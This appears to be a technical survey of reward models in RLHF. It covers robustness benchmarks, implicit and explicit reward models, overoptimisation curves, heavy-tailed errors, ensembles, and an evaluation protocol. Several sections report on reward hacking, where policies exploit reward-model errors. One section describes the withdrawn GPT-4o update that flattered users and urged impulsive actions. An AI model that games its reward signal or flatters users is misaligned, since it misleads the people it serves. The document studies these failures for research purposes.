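To test whether style bias carries over to the policy, Liu and colleagues examined four reward models trained on different preference datasets, and a policy trained against each with PPO. Policies from reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat lost less of their score when an outside benchmark corrected for length and formatting. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench results correlated at 0.55 with policy performance, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This is weak evidence, because the reported p-value of 0.07 for the higher correlation is about what 12 independent data points would give, and four reward models tested on three kinds of task don't provide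 that many. The datasets also differ in ways other than style bias, and those differences could have affected the policies.

### Rewording the same answers

reWordBench applies 28 changes to the pairs in the original RewardBench. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side or appending a meaningless phrase. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, paraphrases and the mistakes that creep in when software converts speech to text. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program without affecting what it does.

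Wu and colleagues tested seven conventional and three generative reward models, all ranked near the top of RewardBench, on the benchmark's response pairs after changing them in 28 ways. Accuracy fell substantially for both types of model, sometimes below 50%. The conventional model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Overfitting to the benchmark's wording may help explain why RewardBench scores poorly predict which top reward model is the best teacher.

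RewardBench's mathematics pairs have a flaw, in that every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had been using the box as a sign of correctness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* likewise warns that conventional reward models can become less accurate when the format of a reasoning path changes.

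Some changes barely affected accuracy but shifted the scores a lot, which Wu and colleagues suggest could make reinforcement learning unstable. A shift cancels out in training only when all the policy's samples on a prompt share it.

### Training on paraphrases

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues trained one on human ratings and penalised it for scoring a response y differently from its paraphrase ỹ. With s as the human rating, the loss is the average of

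( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

The first term stops the model from avoiding the penalty by giving every output the same score. The second applies only to edits that should preserve quality, so it doesn't directly discourage a large drop in score when a digit is wrong. With α = 10, accuracy on RewardBench before and after the changes was as follows.

| Category | Standard, before | Standard, after | Penalised, before | Penalised, after |
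|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalised model lost less accuracy in every category, partly because it started with lower accuracy. On safety, it was less accurate than the standard model both before and after the changes. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same ratings helped less than the penalty, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

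Oddly, the penalty didn't consistently help with paraphrases. The loss of accuracy on paraphrased pairs hardly changed for harder chat (from 6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly for reasoning (from 4.9 to 5.5). For the other changes, the loss fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points and from 21.9 to 16.6. Since the penalised model also became less accurate on the original pairs, the penalty may have made its scores smoother in general, and so less sensitive to real differences.

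Wu and colleagues tested both reward models with best-of-64 sampling and by fine-tuning a policy on the selected answers, but not with policy-gradient training. In both settings, the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, preferred the results from the penalised model, in up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the paraphrases used in training, so the reward model may have learned to give higher scores to the judge's own style of writing.

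*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used reWordBench to compare its own training method with standard ones.

### Using a language model as its own reward model

The form of the reward model can also make it depend on wording. DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, but the trained policy can then serve as one, with the score

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

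This is an *implicit* reward model, because it scores an output by how much more likely training has made that output. An *explicit* reward model uses the vector u described above. The two can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss, but earlier studies found that implicit models are usually less accurate on new data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to individual tokens.

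Razin and colleagues' theory is easiest to follow with one-word answers. Suppose annotators prefer "Yes" to "No". A language model's final layer has a separate row of weights for each word, and the loss depends only on the difference between log π(Yes) and log π(No). If the activations stay fixed, training changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No", so the margin between "Sure" and "Never" remains zero however long training lasts. They prove that an implicit reward model's accuracy on such unseen words is exactly 50%. Training an explicit reward model changes the shared vector u, so the model can learn to score "Sure" above "Never" if the activations for "Sure" resemble those for "Yes".

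With longer answers, training the model to prefer one answer may even lower the score of another with the same meaning. For example, if "agree" and "support" both fit the same place in a sentence, making "agree" more likely can make "support" less likely.

In an experiment with small language models, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both types ordered the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

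Experiments with larger datasets and six language models gave less extreme results. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
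| RewardMATH | Mathematics in other wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit and implicit reward models both lose accuracy when the wording changes, but implicit ones are less accurate on the reworded pairs. On new subjects, however, implicit models trained on UltraFeedback are about 10 points more accurate than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues can't fully explain that advantage.

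One proposed explanation for why implicit reward models do badly is that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Researchers tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is much harder to do than to check. The implicit model recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but never generated one, so on this task it did not need to learn to write correct answers in order to judge them.

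RM-Bench seems to contradict these findings. Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same four datasets, and the DPO models were 2.0 to 5.3 points more accurate. The most likely explanation is that the training data came largely from general conversations and questions, whereas three of RM-Bench's four categories are mathematics, code and safety. The test may therefore resemble the change of subject that favours implicit models. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

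Razin and colleagues measured accuracy and margins but did not train policies against either type of reward model. The explicit models gave larger margins relative to the spread of their scores, which should help policy-gradient training if the margins reflect quality. The results also suggest that DPO might train a policy less well than reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, partly because the DPO policy itself learns from specific wording.

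### Training on adversarial outputs

Fixed lists of edits can miss weaknesses that a policy would find. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) search for these weaknesses by using reinforcement learning to train a policy to produce outputs that are poor and unlike the reward model's training data but still get high scores. They then add those outputs to that data. The search exposed weaknesses even in the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. Bukharin and colleagues report that retraining reduced reward hacking and improved the policies that RLHF produced.

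*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also retrains a reward model on failures found with the model's own help. In experiments with best-of-N, PPO and DPO, the new reward model led to outputs of about the same quality as the original did, and slightly better ones with PPO and DPO. Greater robustness seems to have done little harm in these experiments, but it didn't improve the policy much either.

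Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, refine the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it, by modelling a distribution of possible rewards for each answer. They report gains of up to 5.97% on safety-critical tasks and say that reward hacking began later in their reinforcement learning experiments. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead adapts the reward model during training, using the policy's internal activations.

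It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in these policies comes from robustness itself. Adversarial outputs also extend the reward model's coverage, and refining scores may make them more accurate in general. A reward model trained on an equal number of ordinary new comparisons would be a fairer baseline than the original model.

### Whether smoothness itself helps

The evidence that smoothness produces better policies is thin. The closest experiments concern the size of a reward model's activations. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that the length of u stays close to 1 during training. Bradley-Terry training therefore increases margins mainly by moving the activations of preferred and rejected outputs further apart, or by lining up their difference with u. They argue that activations whose lengths vary too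 much make a reward model overfit, and they add the penalty

λ · ( average score of all outputs in the batch )²

to the loss, where λ sets its strength. If ‖u‖ is about 1, the earlier inequality implies that a score can't move much further than the activations do. Keeping the activations under control could therefore make scores smoother, but Hong and colleagues did not measure how scores respond to small edits. By robustness they mean accuracy on new prompts and on outputs from language models that did not contribute to the training data.

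The penalty is the square of the batch's average score, so its gradient is the same for every score in the batch. This doesn't fit their description of it as pushing back hardest on extreme scores. The penalty fixes the zero point that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, and it doesn't directly reduce any margin. The activations varied less in length with the penalty, though, so it may work indirectly through the shared weights.

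Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RLOO) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against eight-billion-parameter reward models trained with and without the penalty. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the penalty shortened the policy's answers by 40% and raised its win rate by 7%. The shorter answers suggest that the reward model was less biased towards length. However, the penalty also raised the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5%, so the policy could have improved because of accuracy, robustness, smoothness or some combination.

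*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) also constrains the activations. Its GRM reward models had hard accuracies of 45% to 49% on RM-Bench, so they did not overcome style bias. In the earlier comparison of four public reward models, a GRM model produced the best policy for five of the six starting policies. But two of the four reward models were GRM models, and these two differed from the others in more than regularisation.

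*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that regularising gradients reduces reward hacking with both learned and verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward has no learned scorer to smooth, so any benefit in that case must come from changing how the policy trains.

A direct test would train copies of the same policy against reward models that differ in L but have similar accuracy, similar robustness and the same score scale. It would need to include tasks where one token can decide whether an answer is correct, because a smooth reward model is most likely to fail on those.

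## Overoptimisation: how a reward model behaves under strong pressure

A reward model can rank a policy's outputs accurately, give them clearly different scores and barely change those scores after harmless edits, yet still make the policy worse if training goes on long enough. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the ground-truth reward stalls or falls. Early in training, the policy's outputs vary widely in quality, so a higher score usually means a better answer. Later, most outputs score highly, and the highest scores increasingly go to outputs that the reward model overrates.

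In one example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave a language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They sampled up to 30,000 answers and noted which one a small reward model scored highest. A much larger reward model served as the ground truth.

| Samples | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy reward | Ground-truth reward |
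|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled paragraph about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 samples, the small reward model picked the right answer. With 100, it picked a tornado. Results for a single prompt jump around like this, and a clear rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. (The larger reward model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so the simulated ground truth has errors of its own.)

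### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

For the full experiment, Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of them. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty.

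They plotted the ground-truth reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. With the starting reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the averages well:

best-of-N: reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a determines how fast the ground-truth reward rises at first, and b determines how soon it starts to fall.

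Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), which is very sensitive to b. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10 to d = 20 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0.

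Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't describe the very start of training.

Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods, so the ground-truth reward peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the result, but going through the same data four times didn't.

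A larger policy of six billion parameters started better and gained less from optimisation, but its ground-truth reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much the two methods optimise. The two methods' ground-truth rewards were more alike at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

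Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the ground-truth reward at any given distance from that point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later experiments reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, but also showed that the curve is hard to predict from one number. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss withstand optimisation equally well. Wen and colleagues' best-of-N results suggest otherwise, because reward models with similar accuracy didn't always show similar declines.

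Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds should add b · d · log k to the final reward, provided a and b stay the same. The second round would add 0.69 · b · d, the third 0.41 · b · d and the fourth 0.29 · b · d. This roughly matches later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, in which the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

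These policies are all small by current standards. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

### The simplest case: quality plus random noise

Suppose that the proxy reward r is the ground-truth reward r\* plus noise z:

r = r\* + z

Across the policy's outputs to a prompt, let r\* and z be independent and normally distributed with averages of zero. The correlation ρ between the proxy and the ground truth then satisfies

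ρ² = variance of r\* / (variance of r\* + variance of z)

Among outputs with a proxy score of c, the average ground-truth reward is ρ² · c. Each point of proxy gain therefore brings, on average, ρ² points of ground-truth gain, and the remaining 1 − ρ² is noise.

Ranking accuracy also follows from ρ. For a random pair of outputs, the true margin and the proxy margin are jointly normal with the same correlation ρ. Scale both to a standard deviation of 1, call the true margin u, and write the proxy margin as

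ρ · u + √(1 − ρ²) · w

where w is an independent normal variable. Now draw u and w as the coordinates of a point. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The true margin changes sign across one line through the origin and the proxy margin across another, and the angle between the two lines is arccos ρ. The reward model orders the pair wrongly when the point lies in either of the two opposite wedges between the lines. Those wedges cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions, so

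accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen and colleagues use the same model but leave the accuracy as an integral, which they solve numerically.

| Accuracy | ρ | Ground-truth gain per point of proxy gain (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When accuracy is low, small differences in it matter a great deal. The five trained reward models in Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment had on-policy accuracies from 58.7% to 66.0%. Under this model, the least accurate reward model would yield 0.07 points of ground-truth gain per point of proxy gain, and the most accurate would yield 0.23, about three times as much.

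The value of ρ² depends on the scale of the scores, though. A developer who multiplied every score by ρ² would get one point of ground truth for each point of proxy. Comparing the policy with one trained on a perfect reward model avoids this problem. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(r / β), which shifts a normal distribution of scores upwards without changing its shape. The size of the shift at a given KL divergence is

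proxy gain = √(2 · KL) standard deviations of the proxy

ground-truth gain = ρ · √(2 · KL) standard deviations of the ground truth

A perfect reward model would give a gain of √(2 · KL), so an imperfect one gives a share ρ of that. At 75% accuracy, that share is 71%.

The gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. In best-of-N, the highest proxy score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean with 16 samples, 3.24 with 1,000 and about 4.25 with 60,000. At 75% accuracy, the ground-truth gains are 1.25, 2.29 and 3.00 standard deviations, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds less than the first 16 do.

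But under this model, the ground-truth reward never falls. Plotted against d, it is a straight line, like the curves of Gao and colleagues when b is zero. Normal noise can explain why a policy improves less than its proxy score suggests, but a decline must have another cause. Wen and colleagues compared the model's predicted relationship between accuracy and ground-truth gain with the results of their best-of-N runs, and some of their reward models were far from the predicted curve.

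### Errors that depend on the output

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Random noise causes its mildest form, which Gao and colleagues call *regressional*. They attribute the declines mainly to the *extremal* form, in which a pattern that held in the reward model's training data breaks down for unusual outputs. If longer answers in the data were always better, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The error then grows as the policy writes longer answers, so it depends on the output.

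Errors can cause true quality to decline even if they average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores outputs perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of those in between. The table gives the average true quality of outputs that score above a cut-off, both for this reward model and for one that adds the same noise to every output.

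| Proxy score above | Noise on every output | Noise on middling outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |

The reward model with noise on middling outputs makes fewer ranking errors, and it is the better guide under weak selection. Under strong selection it becomes much the worse one. To score above 3 without noise, an output needs a true quality above 3, which only about one in 740 has. Middling outputs are common, and enough of them get a large positive error to make up 97% of the outputs above that cut-off. (Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0 as the cut-off rises. It actually recovers slowly towards 1, because the best of the middling outputs need the least luck, but independent noise would let it grow without limit.)

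A developer who checked this reward model separately on poor, middling and good outputs would find no bias in any group. The problem would be visible in the spread of its errors, which is large in one group and zero in the others.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues' main results concern how often a reward model makes enormous errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Wealth is an example, since a few people hold thousands of times more than the average. Normal distributions have light tails.

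They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. For example, a new policy could raise the total probability of outputs scoring above some high score t to 10/t. These outputs alone would then contribute more than 10 points to the average. If the starting policy produces them with probability 1/t³, the KL divergence is 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. If the starting probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

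With t = 1,000,000, the new policy behaves exactly like the old one 99.999% of the time. Its average ground-truth reward is therefore nearly unchanged unless the ground truth is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this combination of an enormous proxy reward, hardly any KL penalty and no real improvement.

Selecting outputs by score fails in a similar way when the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the cut-off score rises, the average quality of the outputs above it returns to the starting average, because almost every top score comes from a huge error. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit.

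The theorem about KL divergence shows only that bad policies with high proxy rewards exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find these policies and is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL divergence. Bounding the reward, for example with a sigmoid, rules out the problem, because a very rare output can't contribute much to the average if no score exceeds 1. But it also discards real information when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program with a capped reward, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

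One study tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens could have had either heavy or light tails.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that maximised Starling's score. The best one scored only about 2.2, and the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, about the same as picking the best of 1.7 million samples, and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

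These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely for the two models, though both are old and the search covered a tiny part of the possible outputs. Light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, since two heavy tails can cancel. Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely.

Heavy tails can't explain the worst declines. If errors are independent of quality, a method that only shifts probability towards higher scores can't bring average quality below its starting level, however heavy the tail. Yet training on raw scores made Fu and colleagues' policy far worse than its starting point. Their reward model must have overrated outputs that were worse than usual, the harmful kind of error described earlier. Kwa and colleagues likewise conclude that the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came from errors that depended on quality. They suggest designing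 reward models whose errors are independent of quality, but leave open how to do it.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and look for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores. They take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average:

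average score − λ · variance of the scores

An invented example with five reward models shows the difference, with λ = 0.5.

| Output | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 6, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.4 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Fair answer | 0.3 from all five | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 2 from all five | 2 | 2 | 2 |

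The average ranks the first bad answer above the fair one, while the two cautious methods rank the fair one higher. None of the three methods helps with the last answer.

Taking the lowest score or the variance across several reward models makes sense only if the models share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't give them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

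Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design using open models and, in half their experiments, flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the ground-truth model had 7 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble contained five reward models that started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the layer that produces the score and in the order of the training examples.

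In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final ground-truth reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single reward model. The two cautious methods showed no decline. Simple averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't prevent it. Adding a weak penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, twenty times stronger, and the policy then improved much less. Ensembles also helped with larger reward models and larger datasets, so in these tests they provided a benefit that scale alone did not.

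### Errors that every member shares

The model of normal noise shows how much the result depends on the members being different. Suppose a single reward model is 75% accurate, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of c. Averaging k members multiplies the noise variance by

c + (1 − c)/k

With five members and independent errors, the noise variance falls to a fifth and accuracy rises to 86.6%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, accuracy rises only to 79.0%, and even an unlimited number of members would raise it only to 80.4%.

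Eisenstein and colleagues tested ways of making ensemble members more different. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on every task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group, accuracy on ordinary test data varied by about one percentage point or less. Even so, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 outputs more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. Disagreement increased during reinforcement learning, as the policy moved away from the data the reward models were trained on.

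Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest reward models were used to choose summaries by best-of-N, the win rate against the starting policy was 90.0% for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. In reinforcement learning, where a larger T5 reward model scored the outputs, those scores fell during training most often with single reward models and least often with pretraining ensembles.

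That judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was judging. Evaluation with a separate language model not trained on that data showed more overoptimisation, so the first judge probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

Some errors appeared in every member:

- Policies trained for helpfulness put about half of their answers into list form, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data looked like that.
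- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong.

Some of this comes from annotators' slight preference for copied text and longer summaries, which training greatly exaggerated. Their preferences don't explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about close decisions near their training data but extrapolate in the same way far from it. If so, their scores agree most far from the training data, where the developer most needs disagreement as a warning.

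Eisenstein and colleagues also found little benefit from cautious scoring. Averaging the reward models' scores usually worked best or nearly best, and using the lowest score did worse than the alternatives. Their results may differ from Coste and colleagues' because the latter flipped labels at random, which doesn't push every reward model towards the same feature as a human labelling habit can. The two studies also used different models and judges, which could explain the difference too.

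Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, and later work has mostly looked for versions that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several of these. Ensemble members can share one network and differ only in their final layers, or each can add a small set of trainable weights to a shared model, which one comparison found more effective against reward hacking. Another approach averages the weights of several trained reward models into one. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, averaging five models avoided the collapse that raw scores caused, but it did less well than their bounded reward. *UMM-RM* notes that single reward models can still have systematic biases, and lower-compute ensembles share even more of their training than those Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

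A penalty based on distance from the training data would not rely on disagreement. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues works this way, and Eisenstein and colleagues recommend more research on this approach.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A commercial example is the update to GPT-4o, the language model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and admitted that it had not caught the problem before launch.

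OpenAI had experience with such releases, as this version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, Willison (2025) relays in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The mistake also reached a large audience, as ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI says, in a passage reproduced on its developer forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. In this update, it says, it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the model drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

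This could be the falling part of one of Gao and colleagues' curves, but showing that would require evidence that the model first improved and then got worse as training continued. OpenAI's explanation fits a different problem equally well. If users tend to approve of flattering answers, a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly will teach flattery from the start.

Gao and colleagues describe this mismatch between the labels and what people actually want as a second source of overoptimisation, and say their experiments can't capture it. In a simulation, the ground-truth model's judgement is correct by definition. An ensemble would not help much, because reward models trained on the same short-term approval would all learn to reward answers that win it. To detect the problem, a developer would need another measure of whether the answers had served the user, such as the user's opinion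 some weeks later.

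## Measuring a reward model before training with it

A team choosing between two reward models can measure most of the properties that matter without training a policy. The measurements should use the policy, prompts and algorithm planned for training, because a reward model that suits one combination may fail with another.

### A test with 200 prompts

The team draws 200 of its training prompts at random and samples 16 outputs for each from the starting policy. Each candidate reward model scores all 3,200 outputs. The team then standardises each model's scores across all the outputs, as Razin and colleagues did, to put the models on one scale.

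Next come trusted labels, of two kinds. Annotators compare 500 pairs of outputs, two or three pairs per prompt, which gives on-policy accuracy and calibration. (Calibration needs the raw margins, since standardising changes them.) They also rate all 16 outputs for 50 of the prompts, which gives a best-of-N curve for every N up to 16. If a candidate ranks an output i-th among the 16, the chance that it would win a random draw of N of them is

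C(16 − i, N − 1) / C(16, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average rating, weighted by these chances, is the expected quality of best-of-N. Frick and colleagues plot similar curves for up to 32 samples, using tasks with checkable answers. On MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems, many of their reward models overoptimised.

For the robustness test, a language model edits 200 of the outputs in three ways. It paraphrases them, adds headings and bullet points, or makes one fact wrong. A person checks 100 of the edits.

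| Step | Material | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3,200 outputs | Minutes of computing |
| Scoring | 3,200 scores per candidate | Under five minutes per candidate |
| Accuracy and calibration | 500 comparisons | 33 hours of annotation |
| Best-of-N curves | 800 ratings | 40 hours of annotation |
| Edits | 600 edited outputs, 100 checked | 5 hours of checking |

The annotation times are estimates based on four minutes per comparison and three minutes per rating or check. The scoring time is estimated from the speed that Malik and colleagues report for RewardBench 2. Human labour takes up nearly all the time, and all candidates share the same labels, so testing a third reward model adds only minutes. If the tasks have an answer key, labelling takes almost no human work.

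### Two candidates that disagree

Here are invented results for two candidate reward models. Score changes are in standard deviations of a candidate's scores within a prompt, and best-of-N gains in standard deviations of the ratings within a prompt.

| Measure | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy accuracy | 72% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Calibration error | 12 points | 5 points |
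| Calibration error after rescaling | 3 points | 4 points |
| Typical score change, paraphrase | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score change, headings and bullets added | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Score change, one fact made wrong | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Best-of-4 gain | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-16 gain | 0.62 | 0.93 |

Only pairs on which two candidate reward models disagree affect the comparison of their accuracy. Suppose A alone is right on 70 of 500 pairs and B alone on 45. A is then more accurate by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9. The true interval is a little wider because pairs from the same prompt aren't fully independent. A team that only wants to know which model is more accurate could label just the 115 pairs on which the models disagree, instead of all 500.

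The difference in reward variance between A and B matters under RLOO but not under GRPO. If errors behave like normally distributed noise, accuracies of 72% for A and 67% for B imply correlations with the ground truth of 0.64 and 0.51. Under RLOO, early progress should be roughly proportional to this correlation times the standard deviation of the scores. That product is 0.28 for A and 0.34 for B, so B should start about 20% faster. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which leaves only the correlation, so A should start about 25% faster. Calibration gives little reason to choose one over the other, because dividing all of A's margins by a single constant removes most of its calibration error.

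The best-of-N curves are more worrying for A. Under the same noise model, A's accuracy predicts gains of 0.66 for best-of-4 and 1.13 for best-of-16. Its actual gain for best-of-16 is only 0.62, so its mistakes must be concentrated among the outputs it scores highest. B's gains are close to the predicted 0.52 and 0.90. The edits suggest a cause, since adding bullet points raises A's score three times as much as adding a factual error lowers it.

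The ratings cover only 50 prompts, though. If the gap in quality between the two candidates' picks has a standard deviation of 1.1 across prompts, the 95% interval for B's lead at best-of-16 runs from about 0 to 0.6. Annotators could halve the width of the interval by rating only the two top picks on the other 150 prompts, which would take at most 300 more ratings.

Given these results, A is a reasonable choice for best-of-4 or a short GRPO run, and B is safer for long training. The test is also worth rerunning with the formatting stripped from outputs before A scores them, which needs no new labels.

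### What ten reward models can show

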